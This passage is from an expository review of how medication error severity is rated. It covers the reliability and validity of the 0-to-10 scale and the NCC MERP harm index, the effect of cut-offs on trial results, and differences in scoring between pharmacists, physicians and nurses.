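To test validity, the British, Brazilian and Bath researchers included errors whose outcomes they knew. The Brazilian scores were "largely in line" with the outcomes of the 16 such cases, and the Bath scores also matched the outcomes.

In Jones and colleagues' check, seven judges scored 15 injection errors from the literature, five each with minor, moderate and severe outcomes. A mean score below 3 counted as minor, 3 to 7 as moderate and above 7 as severe. The panel's mean fell in the correct band for 13 of the 15 errors. One of the two exceptions had a severe outcome and a mean of 6.6.

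Thirteen out of 15 is far better than the five expected from guessing, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval for the true proportion runs from about 60% to 98%. A larger sample would narrow this interval but would not solve two other problems.

Clinicians are more likely to publish an error when something memorable happened, so published errors with severe outcomes probably include many whose danger is obvious, such as a large overdose of a toxic drug. Case report authors also know the outcome and may include the details that explain it. A panel that does well on such cases could still do badly on the ordinary errors that hospitals most need help with, where usually nobody knows what would have happened.

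The other problem is that an actual outcome describes one patient, while the judges have to imagine a typical patient. Suppose an error kills one patient in twenty and leaves the rest unharmed. Based on a published report of the death, the error would count as severe, and a panel that gave it a 4 would look mistaken even if it had judged the risk correctly. The severe error that scored 6.6 might be such a case, or the judges might have underestimated it. The gap between 6.6 and 7 is also small enough that it might just be the measurement error that remains after averaging seven judges' scores.

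The known-outcome cases therefore show that clinicians can separate clearly trivial errors from clearly dangerous ones, but they can't establish whether an error that scores 6 is worse than one that scores 5, or whether 7 is the right cutoff.

### The scale in use

Judges can score dozens of errors in about an hour. Assunção-Costa, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, used the scale for 203 errors that observers had recorded on two wards of a Brazilian university hospital. They grouped similar errors, which left 67 cases. A physician, a nurse and two pharmacists then scored the cases. The pharmacists took 40 and 52 minutes, the physician 48 and the nurse 62.

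That is about 45 seconds per case for each judge, or three minutes of staff time per case for the whole panel. The Bath judges took an average of 49 minutes to score 50 errors on two scales, or just under a minute per error. At the Brazilian speed, three extra judges would have added about two and a half hours of work. That is little work compared with observing hundreds of drug rounds, so there is rarely a good reason to stop at the minimum number of judges if more are willing to take part.

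Grouping cut the Brazilian judges' work by two thirds, because each of the other 136 errors received the score of the case that represented it. But if the judges misjudge a case, every error in its group receives that score too. Basil and colleagues grouped errors more narrowly, combining them only if they involved the same drug and newborns with the same diagnosis and weight category.

The Malaysian team also told its judges more than the Bath researchers did. Each description included the baby's weight and diagnosis, and the judges were to assume that the error had reached the patient and happened only once. They could ask questions about the drugs and consult references, but could not share or discuss their scores. The added details remove some of the guesswork about the patient, and the ban on discussion keeps the judges' errors independent, which averaging requires.

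Panel sizes in other studies mostly follow the 1999 advice. In *Medication Errors in Vietnamese Hospitals*, a study of errors in preparing and giving drugs, a panel of one doctor, one nurse and two pharmacists scored each faulty dose. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* used five judges, and Basil and colleagues used six.

Four judges may still be too few when the errors are similar in severity. In the Brazilian hospital, the panel's mean scores ranged only from 2.6 to 7.7, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The invented judges used earlier to explain generalizability theory had a remainder variance of 3.2. If the four Brazilian judges had been equally inconsistent, error would account for 0.8 of the 1.44 variance in the panel's means, and the coefficient for ranking would be 0.44. Four of the invented judges reached 0.83 in the original example, where the cases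 varied more. The Brazilian judges may have been more consistent than this, but a coefficient from the 50 British cases can't show whether they were. Researchers who use the scale would do better to calculate reliability from their own panel's scores, as Jones and colleagues did.

### The cut-offs of 3 and 7

Many studies turn the mean score into a category. They usually follow the rule Jones and colleagues applied to their known outcomes, where below 3 is minor, 3 to 7 is moderate and above 7 is severe. The Vietnamese, Brazilian and resuscitation studies all used it.

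Basil and colleagues defined the bands as 0 to 2, 3 to 6 and 7 to 10. These bands cover the whole numbers a single judge might choose, but a mean of 2.5 or 6.5 falls between two of them. A mean of exactly 7 is severe under this definition but moderate under the usual one. The team classed 79.0% of its 1,288 errors as moderate and 2.3% as severe. These figures are hard to compare with another hospital's without knowing how many means lay close to a boundary.

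A larger problem arises when judges in one country are harsher than those in another. If one country's judges score every case half a point lower, the ranking stays the same, but an error needs a score of 7.5 from the harsher panel to reach 7 with the milder one. Two hospitals with identical errors, scored by different panels, would then report different numbers of severe ones. The half point is hypothetical, but the German scores were significantly lower than the British ones, so some shift is real.

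In the Brazilian ward study, the panel classed 18 of the 203 errors as minor, 168 as moderate and 17 as severe. The lowest mean score was 2.6 and the highest was 7.7, so every minor error had a mean between 2.6 and 3, and every severe one had a mean between 7 and 7.7. A small shift in scoring could therefore have eliminated a category. If the judges had scored every error 0.7 points lower, none would have been severe, and if they had scored every error 0.4 points higher, none would have been minor.

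Assunção-Costa and colleagues report that their average score of 5.2 was well above the 2.7 in the British study and the 3.1 in a later German study of intravenous drugs. They do not know why, but suggest that intravenous drugs and other high-risk medicines may have contributed. There is also some evidence that the judges were harsh. The errors they classed as minor include too much of a lubricating eye drop, and one tablet of a remedy for trapped wind in place of the prescribed drops. Both must have scored at least 2.6, since no case scored lower, but it is difficult to see what harm the judges had in mind on a scale where 0 means no harm. The Brazilian validation could help to show whether the judges were harsher, because they scored the same 50 cases as the British judges and any difference between the two averages would have to come from the judges.

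A hospital could correct for such a shift by having its panel score a shared set of reference cases along with its own errors. If the panel's average for the reference cases were half a point above the published average, the hospital could subtract half a point from all its scores. This works only if the panel is consistently harsher or more lenient, and judges in two countries may also disagree about particular drugs because they treat patients differently.

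### Cut-offs in trials

In a randomised trial, the same panel usually scores the errors from both groups without knowing which group each error came from. A harsh panel therefore can't favour either group, but it can still change the result by changing which errors are counted.

In the trial by Jones and colleagues, for example, nurses and midwives prepared a simulated infusion of an antifungal drug, following either the existing instructions or a version that the researchers had rewritten after testing it with nurses. The main outcome was the share of simulations with at least one moderate or severe error related to the instructions, so the cutoff was a mean score of 3. Such errors occurred in 79 of 133 simulations (59%) with the old instructions and 68 of 140 (49%) with the new ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. However, only 26 simulations with the old instructions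 were free of any related error, compared with 67 with the new ones.

By subtraction, 28 simulations in the old group and 5 in the new group contained only minor errors. Much of the benefit therefore came from reducing errors that the panel had scored below 3. If a harsher panel had scored all of these errors at 3 or above, the comparison would have been 80% against 52%, and the trial would have had a clearly positive main result. Everyone was preparing the same drug, so the same error could recur in many simulations, and moving its score across the cut-off could change the outcome of all of them. The cut-off may well have been in the right place, but readers need to see how close the scores for the common errors were to 3 to judge how secure the result is.

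*The impact of collaborative pharmaceutical care on hospital discharge medication error prevalence* (2025) reports a Dublin trial of a service in which pharmacists joined medical and surgical teams and could change prescriptions themselves. Groups of specialties switched to the service one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Four judges who did not know which service a patient had received scored written descriptions of the errors found at discharge. The judges were hospital or community pharmacists, hospital doctors or general practitioners. The trial used a different cut-off, counting a patient towards the primary outcome if at least one error had a mean score of 5 or more.

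Of the 432 patients whose discharge prescriptions the researchers could assess, 194 had at least one error and 86 had one that reached the cut-off. Those 86 were 49 of the 197 patients under standard care and 37 of the 235 under the new service. The apparent benefit disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors, including whether a pharmacist had been involved in the patient's care. The judges' scoring probably contributed little to this result, since only six of the 251 patients enrolled under the new service had a pharmacist's help with planning or checking their medicines at discharge, the stage where the researchers counted errors.

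The scoring rule can also overstate severity when a patient had several errors, because the researchers used the one with the highest mean. Suppose every error truly deserves a 4, and the panel means vary randomly and independently around that score with a standard deviation of one point, a figure invented for this example. A patient with one error then has a 16% chance of wrongly reaching 5. With two errors the chance is 29%, and with four it is 50%. In the trial, the median number of errors among affected patients was two, and a quarter of them had four or more. A service that prevented only moderate errors could therefore appear to prevent clinically significant ones, because the panel would have fewer errors to overrate. Using more judges would reduce this effect, and so would having new judges rescore errors with means close to 5.

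## Agreement when judges choose a harm category

Many hospitals and researchers have judges put each error directly into a category of harm instead of scoring it from 0 to 10. The categories often come from the index of the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), an American body. The council began work on a standard set of categories in 1996 and revised the index in October 2022. The table paraphrases the nine categories, mostly from *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity*.

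| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error |
| B | Error that did not reach the patient |
| C | Error that reached the patient without harm |
| D | No harm, but the patient needed extra monitoring |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital admission or a longer stay |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | Patient needed an intervention to stay alive |
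| I | Death |

The letters describe actual harm, so they poorly suit errors that somebody caught. The tenfold cisplatin order in the French hospital would be a B, and so would an error with a vitamin tablet that a nurse noticed in time. To classify potential harm, researchers have to change the instructions. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three neonatologists from other hospitals imagined that each error had reached the patient and chose a letter from C to I, because that assumption rules out A and B. *Measuring the Severity of Prescribing Errors*, a systematic review by Garfield, Reynolds and colleagues (2013), found six studies that had used or adapted the index for potential harm.

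### A survey of 101 judges

The largest test of agreement on the index is *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider, 2007). The U.S. Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for medicines, wrote to all 550 contacts in the user database of MEDMARX, an error-reporting system. Of the 119 who agreed to take part, 101 returned a completed survey. Each judge classified 27 error cases with one of three randomly assigned aids: the index alone, a paper algorithm or a computer-based algorithm.

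Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.81). The type of aid made no difference. An algorithm takes judges through a fixed series of questions, which should help those who have trouble choosing among nine definitions. But judges can still disagree if they answer the same question differently, for example because one regards a repeat blood test as monitoring and the other as treatment.

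The wide interval probably reflects the small number of cases. If so, another hundred judges would hardly have narrowed it. The judges were also volunteers who already dealt with error reports, and ordinary ward staff might agree less. It is unclear how much of the harm the judges had to imagine, because Garfield and colleagues count this as a study of potential harm, while later writers describe it as one of actual harm.

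### What merging categories does

Forrey and colleagues then reduced the nine categories to six, because some distinctions seemed ambiguous or too fine. They combined C and D into one category, and E, F and H into another. Kappa rose to 0.74, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.90.

The judges' answers stayed the same, but a C from one judge and a D from another now counted as agreement. Merging categories never lowers percentage agreement, but it also makes agreement by chance more likely, so kappa can rise or fall. In the following invented example, two judges classify the same 100 errors.

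| | Judge B: C | Judge B: D | Judge B: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: C** | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| **Judge A: D** | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| **Judge A: E** | 0 | 2 | 23 |

The judges agree on 76 errors, chance would produce 34.5% agreement, and kappa is 0.63. Most of their disagreements are between C and D. Merging those two categories raises agreement to 96% and chance agreement to 62.5%, so kappa rises to 0.89. Merging D and E instead raises agreement only to 80% and chance agreement to 52%, so kappa falls to 0.58. The rise from 0.61 to 0.74 in the survey therefore suggests that the judges often disagreed within the groups the researchers merged.

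Merging E, F and H puts a patient who needed an hour's treatment for a rash in the same category as one who needed resuscitation, so a hospital can no longer pick out the near-fatal errors. It also disrupts the order of the categories, because E and F come before permanent harm (G) in the original index and H comes after it.

Garfield and colleagues reported that merging categories also improved the match with known outcomes, from 74% to between 81.0% and 83.9%. Some of that gain is automatic, because merging can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse.

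*A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews* grouped the letters differently, into A, B to D, E to H, and I, which put temporary and permanent harm in the same group. A kappa for one grouping is weak evidence of agreement under another, so readers need to know which letters the researchers merged before comparing results.

### Rules and judgement

Judges using the NCC MERP index have to decide whether an error reached the patient and how much harm it did. They can answer the first question from the record, for example by checking whether a nurse gave the dose, but the second depends on a clinician's opinion. Snyder and colleagues (2007), in *Reliability evaluation of the adapted National Coordinating Council Medication Error Reporting*, used an adapted version of the index to evaluate computerised prescribing systems and found it effective for classifying the type of event,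 its preventability and its severity.

Two judges should find it easier to agree on a fact than on an opinion, so rules can replace judgement for facts such as whether an error reached the patient. For severity, a rule can make judges agree on the wrong answer. If a rule classed every tenfold overdose as severe, judges would agree perfectly, but they would give a tenfold overdose of a harmless vitamin the same rating as one of insulin.

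More specific rules also have problems with borderline cases. In *Medication error prevention by clinical pharmacists in two children's hospitals*, Folli, Poole and colleagues (1987) recorded the potential harm from faulty medication orders. Their guidance gave a chemotherapy order for more than ten times the correct dose as an example of a potentially lethal error. The French cisplatin order was for exactly ten times the correct dose, so it would not qualify on a strict reading.

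### Charts and routine reports

Agreement was much lower when judges worked from the records of real patients. In *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (van Doormaal, Mol and colleagues, 2008), five pharmacists and five physicians each assessed 30 possible medication errors in hospital patients. They used the simplified Yale algorithm, a checklist, to judge whether each error had caused the patient's problem, and the NCC MERP index to classify the result. Kappa for the ten judges was 0.25 on the full index.

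Grouping the letters into two categories, harm (E to I) and no harm (A to D), raised kappa only to 0.36. In the American survey, a much less drastic grouping had raised kappa to 0.74. Much of the disagreement in the Dutch study must therefore have been about whether an error had harmed the patient at all, rather than about which neighbouring letter to choose.

Van Doormaal and colleagues suspect that the judges had trouble assessing the context, which seems likely. A hospital patient's kidneys may fail because of too much gentamicin, a severe infection or both, and the judges have to decide which. A short written case can remove that uncertainty by stating what the error did. The mix of cases may also have contributed, because kappa tends to be lower when most errors belong in one or two categories. The study does not isolate either cause, but for a hospital classifying errors from its own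 charts, 0.25 is probably a more realistic expectation than 0.61.

Agreement was also low in HaiPro, a routine incident reporting system in Finland. A local classifier, usually a nurse on the unit, categorises each incident that staff report. For *Inter-rater reliability of medication error classification* (Holmström, Järvinen and colleagues, 2018), a researcher reclassified 288 of the medication errors from their written descriptions. Kappa between the researcher and the original classifiers reached 0.41, the level the team had chosen as acceptable, for only 11 of 42 items, and the outcome for the patient was not among them.

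Many of the descriptions left out necessary information, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two researchers who classified some of the same reports reached 0.41 on 40 of 41 items. They had the advantage of similar backgrounds, and after their first attempt they revised the instructions and reviewed their own answers. Such preparation can produce much higher agreement than routine work does. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, for example, pharmacists who had practised on shared records and discussed their differences reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on potential severity before they started collecting data.

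### Actual harm and potential harm

Judges rating potential harm have to imagine the outcome, so they are likely to agree less than judges rating actual harm. Garfield and colleagues offer some evidence for this. For the scale that Folli's team used, they report kappas of 0.67 to 0.89 for actual harm and 0.32 to 0.37 for potential harm, but they warn that the figures come from two separate studies with different judges.

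The contrast is even weaker than that warning suggests, because the labels are doubtful. Garfield and colleagues attribute the higher pair to the 1987 study, but Folli and colleagues describe their subject as potential harm. The lower pair matches the results in *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (Bates, 1995), where two judges classified the severity of a mixture of actual and potential harm: 247 injuries from drugs and 194 events that could have caused one. An earlier study by Bates's group, on a three-point scale, produced kappas of 0.63 and 0.89, close to the pair credited to Folli. The review may therefore have attached both pairs to the wrong studies.

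The lower kappas also make the judges' raw agreement look worse than it was. The two judges in the 1995 study agreed 85% of the time on whether an event was at least life-threatening, yet kappa was 0.37. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement, which is high because so few events were that serious.

A study at a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand, allows a better comparison because the same three judges assessed both actual and potential harm. A clinical pharmacologist, a neonatologist and a pharmacist independently classified 701 suspected medication incidents among children. Kappa was 0.73 for whether an incident was an adverse drug event, meaning that a drug had injured the child. It was 0.20 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.40) for whether an incident was a potential adverse drug event, meaning an error that could have injured the child but did not.

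For yes-or-no ratings like these, kappa is close to single-judge reliability, so the Spearman-Brown formula can roughly estimate how many judges are needed. To reach a reliability of 0.8, a panel would need two judges to identify actual injuries and 16 to identify potential ones. The estimate of 16 is very uncertain. It would fall to six at the top of the interval for kappa, and at the bottom no number of judges would be enough.

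These kappas measure agreement on whether an incident belonged in a category, not on how severe it was. They most likely differ because an injury leaves evidence in the notes, whereas for potential harm the judges had only their own opinions about what might have happened. The pharmacologist also classed far fewer incidents as potential adverse drug events than the other two judges did, even though all three had worked through practice cases and agreed on written guidelines beforehand.

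The Dunedin judges also classified seriousness, using seven categories. Kappa for the individual categories ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, and merging them into serious and not serious raised it to 0.50. The 0.50 may overstate their agreement, because incidents that a judge had classed as plain medication errors automatically counted as "not serious".

One judge put 55 incidents in the category for interventions to prevent permanent impairment, and another put three there. Because these two judges used the categories so differently, their kappa could not have exceeded 0.63. The difference resembles judge severity on a numerical scale, but no fixed adjustment can correct it, because there is no obvious way to decide which of the 55 incidents should move to another category.

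### What counts as an acceptable tool

Many severity tools have never been tested for reliability. Garfield and colleagues found 40 tools in 60 papers on prescribing errors in hospitals. Researchers had looked at agreement between judges for 17 of them, but they reported a statistic for only ten and gave just a description for the other seven. Five tools had a kappa above 0.7.

In the review, only two tools had both acceptable reliability and validity: the six-category version of the NCC MERP index and Dean and Barber's 0-to-10 scale. Without the merging of categories, the NCC MERP index would have fallen below the 0.7 threshold, since the original nine-category version had a kappa of 0.61. Bryony Dean Franklin, who co-wrote the review, also developed the 0-to-10 scale, which the review discloses as a possible source of bias.

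Garfield and colleagues suggest using the six-category index in clinical practice, because it takes less time, and the 0-to-10 scale in research. They do not say which is more reliable, since a kappa between individual judges can't be compared directly with a generalizability coefficient for the mean of four judges' scores.

Kappa and reliability coefficients can differ greatly for the same ratings. In *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, nine physicians, nurses and pharmacists used the Harm Scale of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to rate 400 cases, 50 for each of eight types of event. Kappa was 0.51 overall, and agreement on the severity of medication events was only "fair". In a generalizability analysis of the ratings, real differences between cases accounted for most of the variance, and the predicted average reliability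 with more than two judges was 0.85. If "more than two" means three, the reliability of one judge is about 0.65, similar to the best results for the 0-to-10 scale.

Part of the gap arises because ordinary kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement, whereas a near miss changes a mean only slightly. The judges in this study agreed most about deaths and least about mild harm, so many of their disagreements were probably small and at the lower end of the scale. A low kappa is therefore a poor reason to reject a panel that will average its scores. But the 0.85 is an average over eight types of event, and the figure for medication errors alone could be lower.

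Averaging letters also requires converting them to numbers. If A to I become 1 to 9, the step from monitoring to temporary harm counts as much as the step from a life-saving intervention to death. A hospital that disagrees can choose other numbers, but this will change the mean scores and possibly the ranking of the errors.

### The same errors on both scales

Researchers in England compared the two approaches on 155 errors that observers had recorded during intravenous infusions at 16 hospital sites. Pairs of local staff, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, agreed on a category from a version of the NCC MERP index reworded for potential harm. Two other pharmacists and two other nurses then scored descriptions of the errors from 0 to 10 without seeing the categories.

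The local staff put 137 errors in category C, 17 in D and one in E. The panel's mean scores ranged from 0 to 4.75, which made 138 errors minor and 17 moderate under the usual cut-off of 3. The two methods therefore produced almost the same overall distribution of severity, but differed greatly on which errors were more serious. The panel scored only six of the 17 category D errors as moderate.

The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.36, which the researchers called weak. But 88% of the errors fell into one category, which limited how high the coefficient could be. Even if the panel had scored every D above every C and the single E above them all, it would have been only about 0.56, assuming no ties among the panel's scores. The methods therefore agreed better than one would expect from a coefficient of 0.36, although still not well. If C and minor count as one category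 and everything above them as another, the two methods agreed on about 86% of the errors, with a kappa of roughly 0.3.

The comparison cannot show whether the scales or the people caused the disagreement. The local staff knew the patients and the wards, while the panel had only short descriptions. Sometimes only ward staff know whether an unusual dose is right or dangerous for a particular patient. But staff at the 16 sites may also have had different ideas of what needs extra monitoring. Separating these explanations would take a study in which the same judges use both scales on the same descriptions, including enough serious errors to fill the upper categories.

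## Differences between pharmacists, physicians and nurses

Most severity panels include more than one profession. If one profession scores errors higher than another, the choice of judges changes how many errors count as serious. If one profession scores more consistently than another, the choice also changes how many judges a panel needs.

### Which professions score higher

Williams and Ashcroft (2009), in *Medication errors*, tested the severity scale of the National Reporting and Learning System, the incident database for England and Wales. The scale has five levels, from no harm to death. The 40 judges worked at a 900-bed teaching hospital in north-west England: ten doctors, ten nurses, ten pharmacists and ten pharmacy technicians, who prepare and supply medicines under a pharmacist's supervision. The judges rated nine error cases on two occasions.

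The mean severity score was 25.0 for technicians, 23.6 for nurses and 19.4 for both pharmacists and doctors. These look like totals over the nine cases. If so, and if the levels are numbered from 1 to 5, the average score per case was 2.8 for technicians, 2.6 for nurses and 2.2 for pharmacists and doctors. Scores also varied widely within each profession, and the same people gave markedly different ratings on the two occasions.

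The judges also estimated how likely they would be to report each error. Pharmacists scored 36.3, nurses 36.2 and doctors 27.9. Pharmacists and doctors gave the same average severity, so the doctors' reluctance to report can't simply mean that they thought the errors were milder. In a database where the person who reports an error also rates its severity, a hospital where nurses file most of the reports may seem to have worse errors than one where pharmacists do, even if the errors are identical.

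Bourne, Shulman and colleagues (2017), in *Reliability of clinical impact grading by healthcare professionals of common prescribing error*, compared ten consultants, ten specialist pharmacists and ten specialist nurses in critical care, from five British hospital trusts. Each judge graded 50 prescribing errors and 55 optimisations (changes that improve a patient's drug treatment where no error was made) on a five-point scale, from no impact to life-threatening for errors or life-saving for optimisations. The cases came from *Pharmacist's review and outcomes*, a study of intensive care units in which almost one prescription in six needed a pharmacist's intervention.

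The table shows how far each profession's average was above the doctors' average.

| Cases | Pharmacists | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | +0.25 | +0.53 |
| Optimisations | +0.50 | +0.39 |

Nurses scored errors about half a point higher than doctors in both studies, although the two used different scales, cases and hospitals. Pharmacists' position is less clear because their scores matched doctors' scores in the 2009 study but fell midway between those of doctors and nurses in the critical care study.

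Bourne and colleagues report P values below 0.001 for all these differences from doctors. The weight these values deserve depends on whether the statistical model allowed for some judges scoring more severely than others. Suppose that judges in the same profession differ with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, a figure invented for this example. Two groups of ten from a single profession would then differ by at least 0.25 points about 16% of the time, and by at least 0.53 points only about 0.3% of the time, just because of who was in each group. The 0.53-point gap between doctors and nurses is therefore much harder to attribute to chance than the 0.25-point gap between doctors and pharmacists.

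No single correction for "pharmacist severity" would work for both errors and optimisations. Nurses scored errors 0.28 points higher than pharmacists did but, by subtraction, scored optimisations 0.11 points lower. In a list containing both kinds of case, nurses would therefore place errors 0.39 points higher relative to optimisations than pharmacists would. Pharmacists may value optimisations more because they understand the benefits better, or because optimising treatment is a large part of their job.

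### Which professions are more consistent

Bourne and colleagues also measured how well judges agreed within each profession. For errors, the intraclass correlation was 0.89 among pharmacists, 0.83 among doctors and 0.74 among nurses. For optimisations, it was 0.88, 0.79 and 0.43, respectively. They described reliability as excellent among pharmacists and doctors and "fair to good" among nurses.

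Those labels mean little without knowing whether the coefficients describe one judge or the mean of all ten. The team's conference abstract, printed in *ESICM LIVES 2016*, specifies a two-way random effects model and absolute agreement, so differences in severity between judges of the same profession count as error. It doesn't specify whether the coefficients are for one judge or the mean of ten. The next table shows both possibilities, using the abstract's three-decimal figures. Everything to the right of the published ICC is derived.

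| Judges and cases | Published ICC | Judges needed for 0.8, if the ICC is for one judge | Reliability of one judge, if the ICC is for the mean of ten | Judges needed for 0.8 in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists, errors | 0.89 | 1 | 0.44 | 6 |
| Pharmacists, optimisations | 0.88 | 1 | 0.43 | 6 |
| Doctors, errors | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Doctors, optimisations | 0.79 | 2 | 0.28 | 11 |
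| Nurses, errors | 0.74 | 2 | 0.22 | 15 |
| Nurses, optimisations | 0.43 | 6 | 0.07 | 54 |

The figures are more likely to be for the mean of ten judges than for a single judge. A reliability of 0.89 for a single pharmacist would be far higher than the 0.50 to 0.67 implied for a single judge in the test of the 0-to-10 scale. The critical care cases were also harder to tell apart. The most common grade was moderate or higher for 76% of them, so most sat in the upper part of a short scale, and this bunching lowers an ICC.

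On that reading, "excellent" reliability means a hospital would need about six pharmacists, or nine doctors, to rank critical care errors to the usual standard. The other reading puts the professions in the same order but leads to very different practical advice.

*Measuring Harm in Health Care* (Walsh, Harik and colleagues, 2017) also found pharmacists the most consistent, by a smaller margin. Clinicians rated the severity of eight types of adverse event, including medication events, falls, infections and pressure ulcers. In a generalizability analysis, a panel of two pharmacists and a panel of three physicians each had a reliability coefficient of 0.83. The inverse Spearman-Brown formula gives a single-judge reliability of about 0.71 for pharmacists and 0.62 for physicians. A panel of two physicians would have a reliability of 0.76, still below 0.8.

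This comparison probably included very few judges. *Reliability of a rating scale to measure severity of adverse healthcare events*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same study, describes nine judges from three professions and three levels of experience. That would mean three pharmacists and three physicians. If two of the physicians were just as consistent as the pharmacists, a third physician with a reliability of about 0.49 would account for the whole difference. The 400 cases make the estimates for these judges fairly precise, but they don't make three pharmacists representative of their profession.

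In the earlier account, agreement measured by kappa was highest among nurses, not pharmacists, which seems to contradict the main finding. The team used a free-marginal kappa, which bases chance agreement on the number of categories, regardless of how often judges use each one. With five categories, chance agreement is always 20%. If three nurses rated every case "mild harm", their free-marginal kappa would be 1, but their reliability would be zero because their ratings would not distinguish between cases. That example is extreme, but judges who keep to a few categories can score well on this kappa and less well in a generalizability analysis. The generalizability analysis is the better guide for a panel that has to rank errors.

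Walsh and colleagues also estimated that a single judge would put about 5% of the "reviews for severe harm" in the wrong category, and that adding a second judge would greatly improve reliability. Whether 5% is a lot depends on what it is a share of. Most hospitals would probably accept a judge missing five of every 100 severe errors. But if the 5% is a share of all decisions about whether harm was severe, and only ten errors in 100 are severe, there would be five wrong decisions for every ten severe errors.

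### Disagreement within one profession

Judges from the same profession can still disagree about severity. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2020), in *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, gave nine incident scenarios to 287 nurses at two Korean hospitals. The nurses assigned each scenario to one of seven categories adapted from the NCC MERP index, ranging from a hazard that had not yet caused an error to an event that may have contributed to a death. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.21.

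The nurses agreed most about surgery at the wrong site, which 203 of them put in the top category. They were much more divided over a mislabelled specimen, which 110 called moderate harm, 66 severe harm and 103 a sentinel event, the category for deaths. A mislabelled specimen causes harm only later, if a doctor treats the wrong patient or misses a cancer, so each nurse had to decide how much of that later harm to count. The nurses were also divided over a dose given at the wrong time, which 107 called mild harm, 91 no harm and 54 a near miss.

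Lee and colleagues published the count of answers in every category, so statistics other than kappa can be calculated. Two nurses picked at random would choose the same category 36% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. If the categories are treated as numbers from 1 to 7, the reliability of a single nurse's rating is about 0.55, and the mean of four nurses' ratings would reach 0.83. This is in line with the results for the 0-to-10 scale, even though a kappa of 0.21 suggests that the ratings are almost worthless. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, and averaging reduces their effect fairly well.

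The single-judge reliability of 0.55 is largely due to the wide range of scenarios, from a late dose to an operation on the wrong part of the body. For the three medication errors alone (a wrong route, an overdose and a wrong time), the same calculation gives 0.20, and a panel would need 16 nurses to reach 0.8. Three cases are far too few for a dependable estimate, but reliability should drop when the cases are more alike.

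Groups of nurses can differ more from each other than professions do. In *Accuracy of harm scores entered into an event reporting system*, Abbasi, Adornetto-Garcia and Johnston (2015) studied nurses who applied the harm definitions of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Lee and colleagues give the kappa from that study as 0.48, more than twice their own. The Korean scale had more categories at the lower end, but this explains little of the gap. Merging its three lowest categories raises kappa only to 0.22, calculated from the published counts.

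Lee and colleagues blame a lack of training. Nearly all of their nurses had received patient safety training, but mostly through lectures and brochures, and only 14% had taken part in case discussions. The researchers also didn't teach the nurses how to use the harm scale beyond printing the definitions on the questionnaire. Korea's patient safety law took effect only in 2015, so the nurses may have had little practice at grading harm. These explanations are plausible, but a comparison between two countries that used different scenarios can't separate them.

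Pharmacists also disagree among themselves. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 79 pharmacists from 56 German hospitals rated the clinical, economic and organisational value of pharmacists' interventions. Each scored 20 cases from a pool of 50, and reliability between judges was poor on all three dimensions. In *Precision of Medication Therapy Problem Identification and Classification*, 19 pharmacists from a single American health system read the same patient cases and listed the medication problems they saw. They agreed 78% of the time on whether a particular problem was present, but the ICC was only 0.30. Both tasks differ from scoring harm, and identifying problems from scratch is probably harder than scoring an error that someone has already described. But the results make it doubtful that being a pharmacist is enough to make someone a reliable judge, and the scale, the cases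 and the instructions must matter as well.

Experience has a modest effect on reliability. In the nine-judge study, the expert judges were slightly more consistent than the others, but reliability did not always rise with experience. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* describes a much larger test, in which an American hospital consortium sent nine scenarios to thousands of quality, risk and safety managers. Kappa was 0.47 for the newer version of the scale and 0.58 among the more experienced judges. Even among these managers, whose job includes classifying incidents, fewer than 60% of respondents agreed on any one score for three of the nine scenarios, compared with eight of nine in the Korean survey.

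### Why a difference in scores can leave reliability unchanged

Dean and Barber found that judges' profession did not affect the reliability of scores on the 0-to-10 scale. This is compatible with the finding that nurses score errors half a point higher than doctors on a much shorter scale. If nurses add the same amount to every case, the ranking and the relative coefficient stay the same. Profession would lower the coefficient only if nurses and doctors disagreed about which errors were worse.

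The same shift becomes important when there is a cut-off. Suppose a hospital investigates every error with a mean severity score of 3.5 or more on the five-point scale, and the mean scores from an all-doctor panel are normally distributed around 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.7. These figures are invented, but the shifts in the next table are those Bourne and colleagues found for errors.

| Panel | Average score | Errors investigated, out of 100 |
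|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 3.00 | 24 |
| Pharmacists only | 3.25 | 36 |
| Nurses only | 3.53 | 52 |

All three panels would rank the 100 errors in the same order, but the nurses would send more than twice as many for investigation as the physicians would. A study that reported only a generalizability coefficient would not show this difference.

The difference between professions could be just as large on the 0-to-10 scale. If the five-point scale is stretched to ten points, physicians score about 1.3 points lower than nurses, with pharmacists roughly halfway between them. This conversion is crude, because judges may use the two scales differently. On the Brazilian wards, Assunção-Costa and colleagues used one physician, one nurse and two pharmacists, so these differences would have nearly cancelled out. Four physicians would have scored about 0.6 points lower. Since the means of all 17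 severe errors lay between 7 and 7.7, an all-physician panel might have rated hardly any errors as severe.

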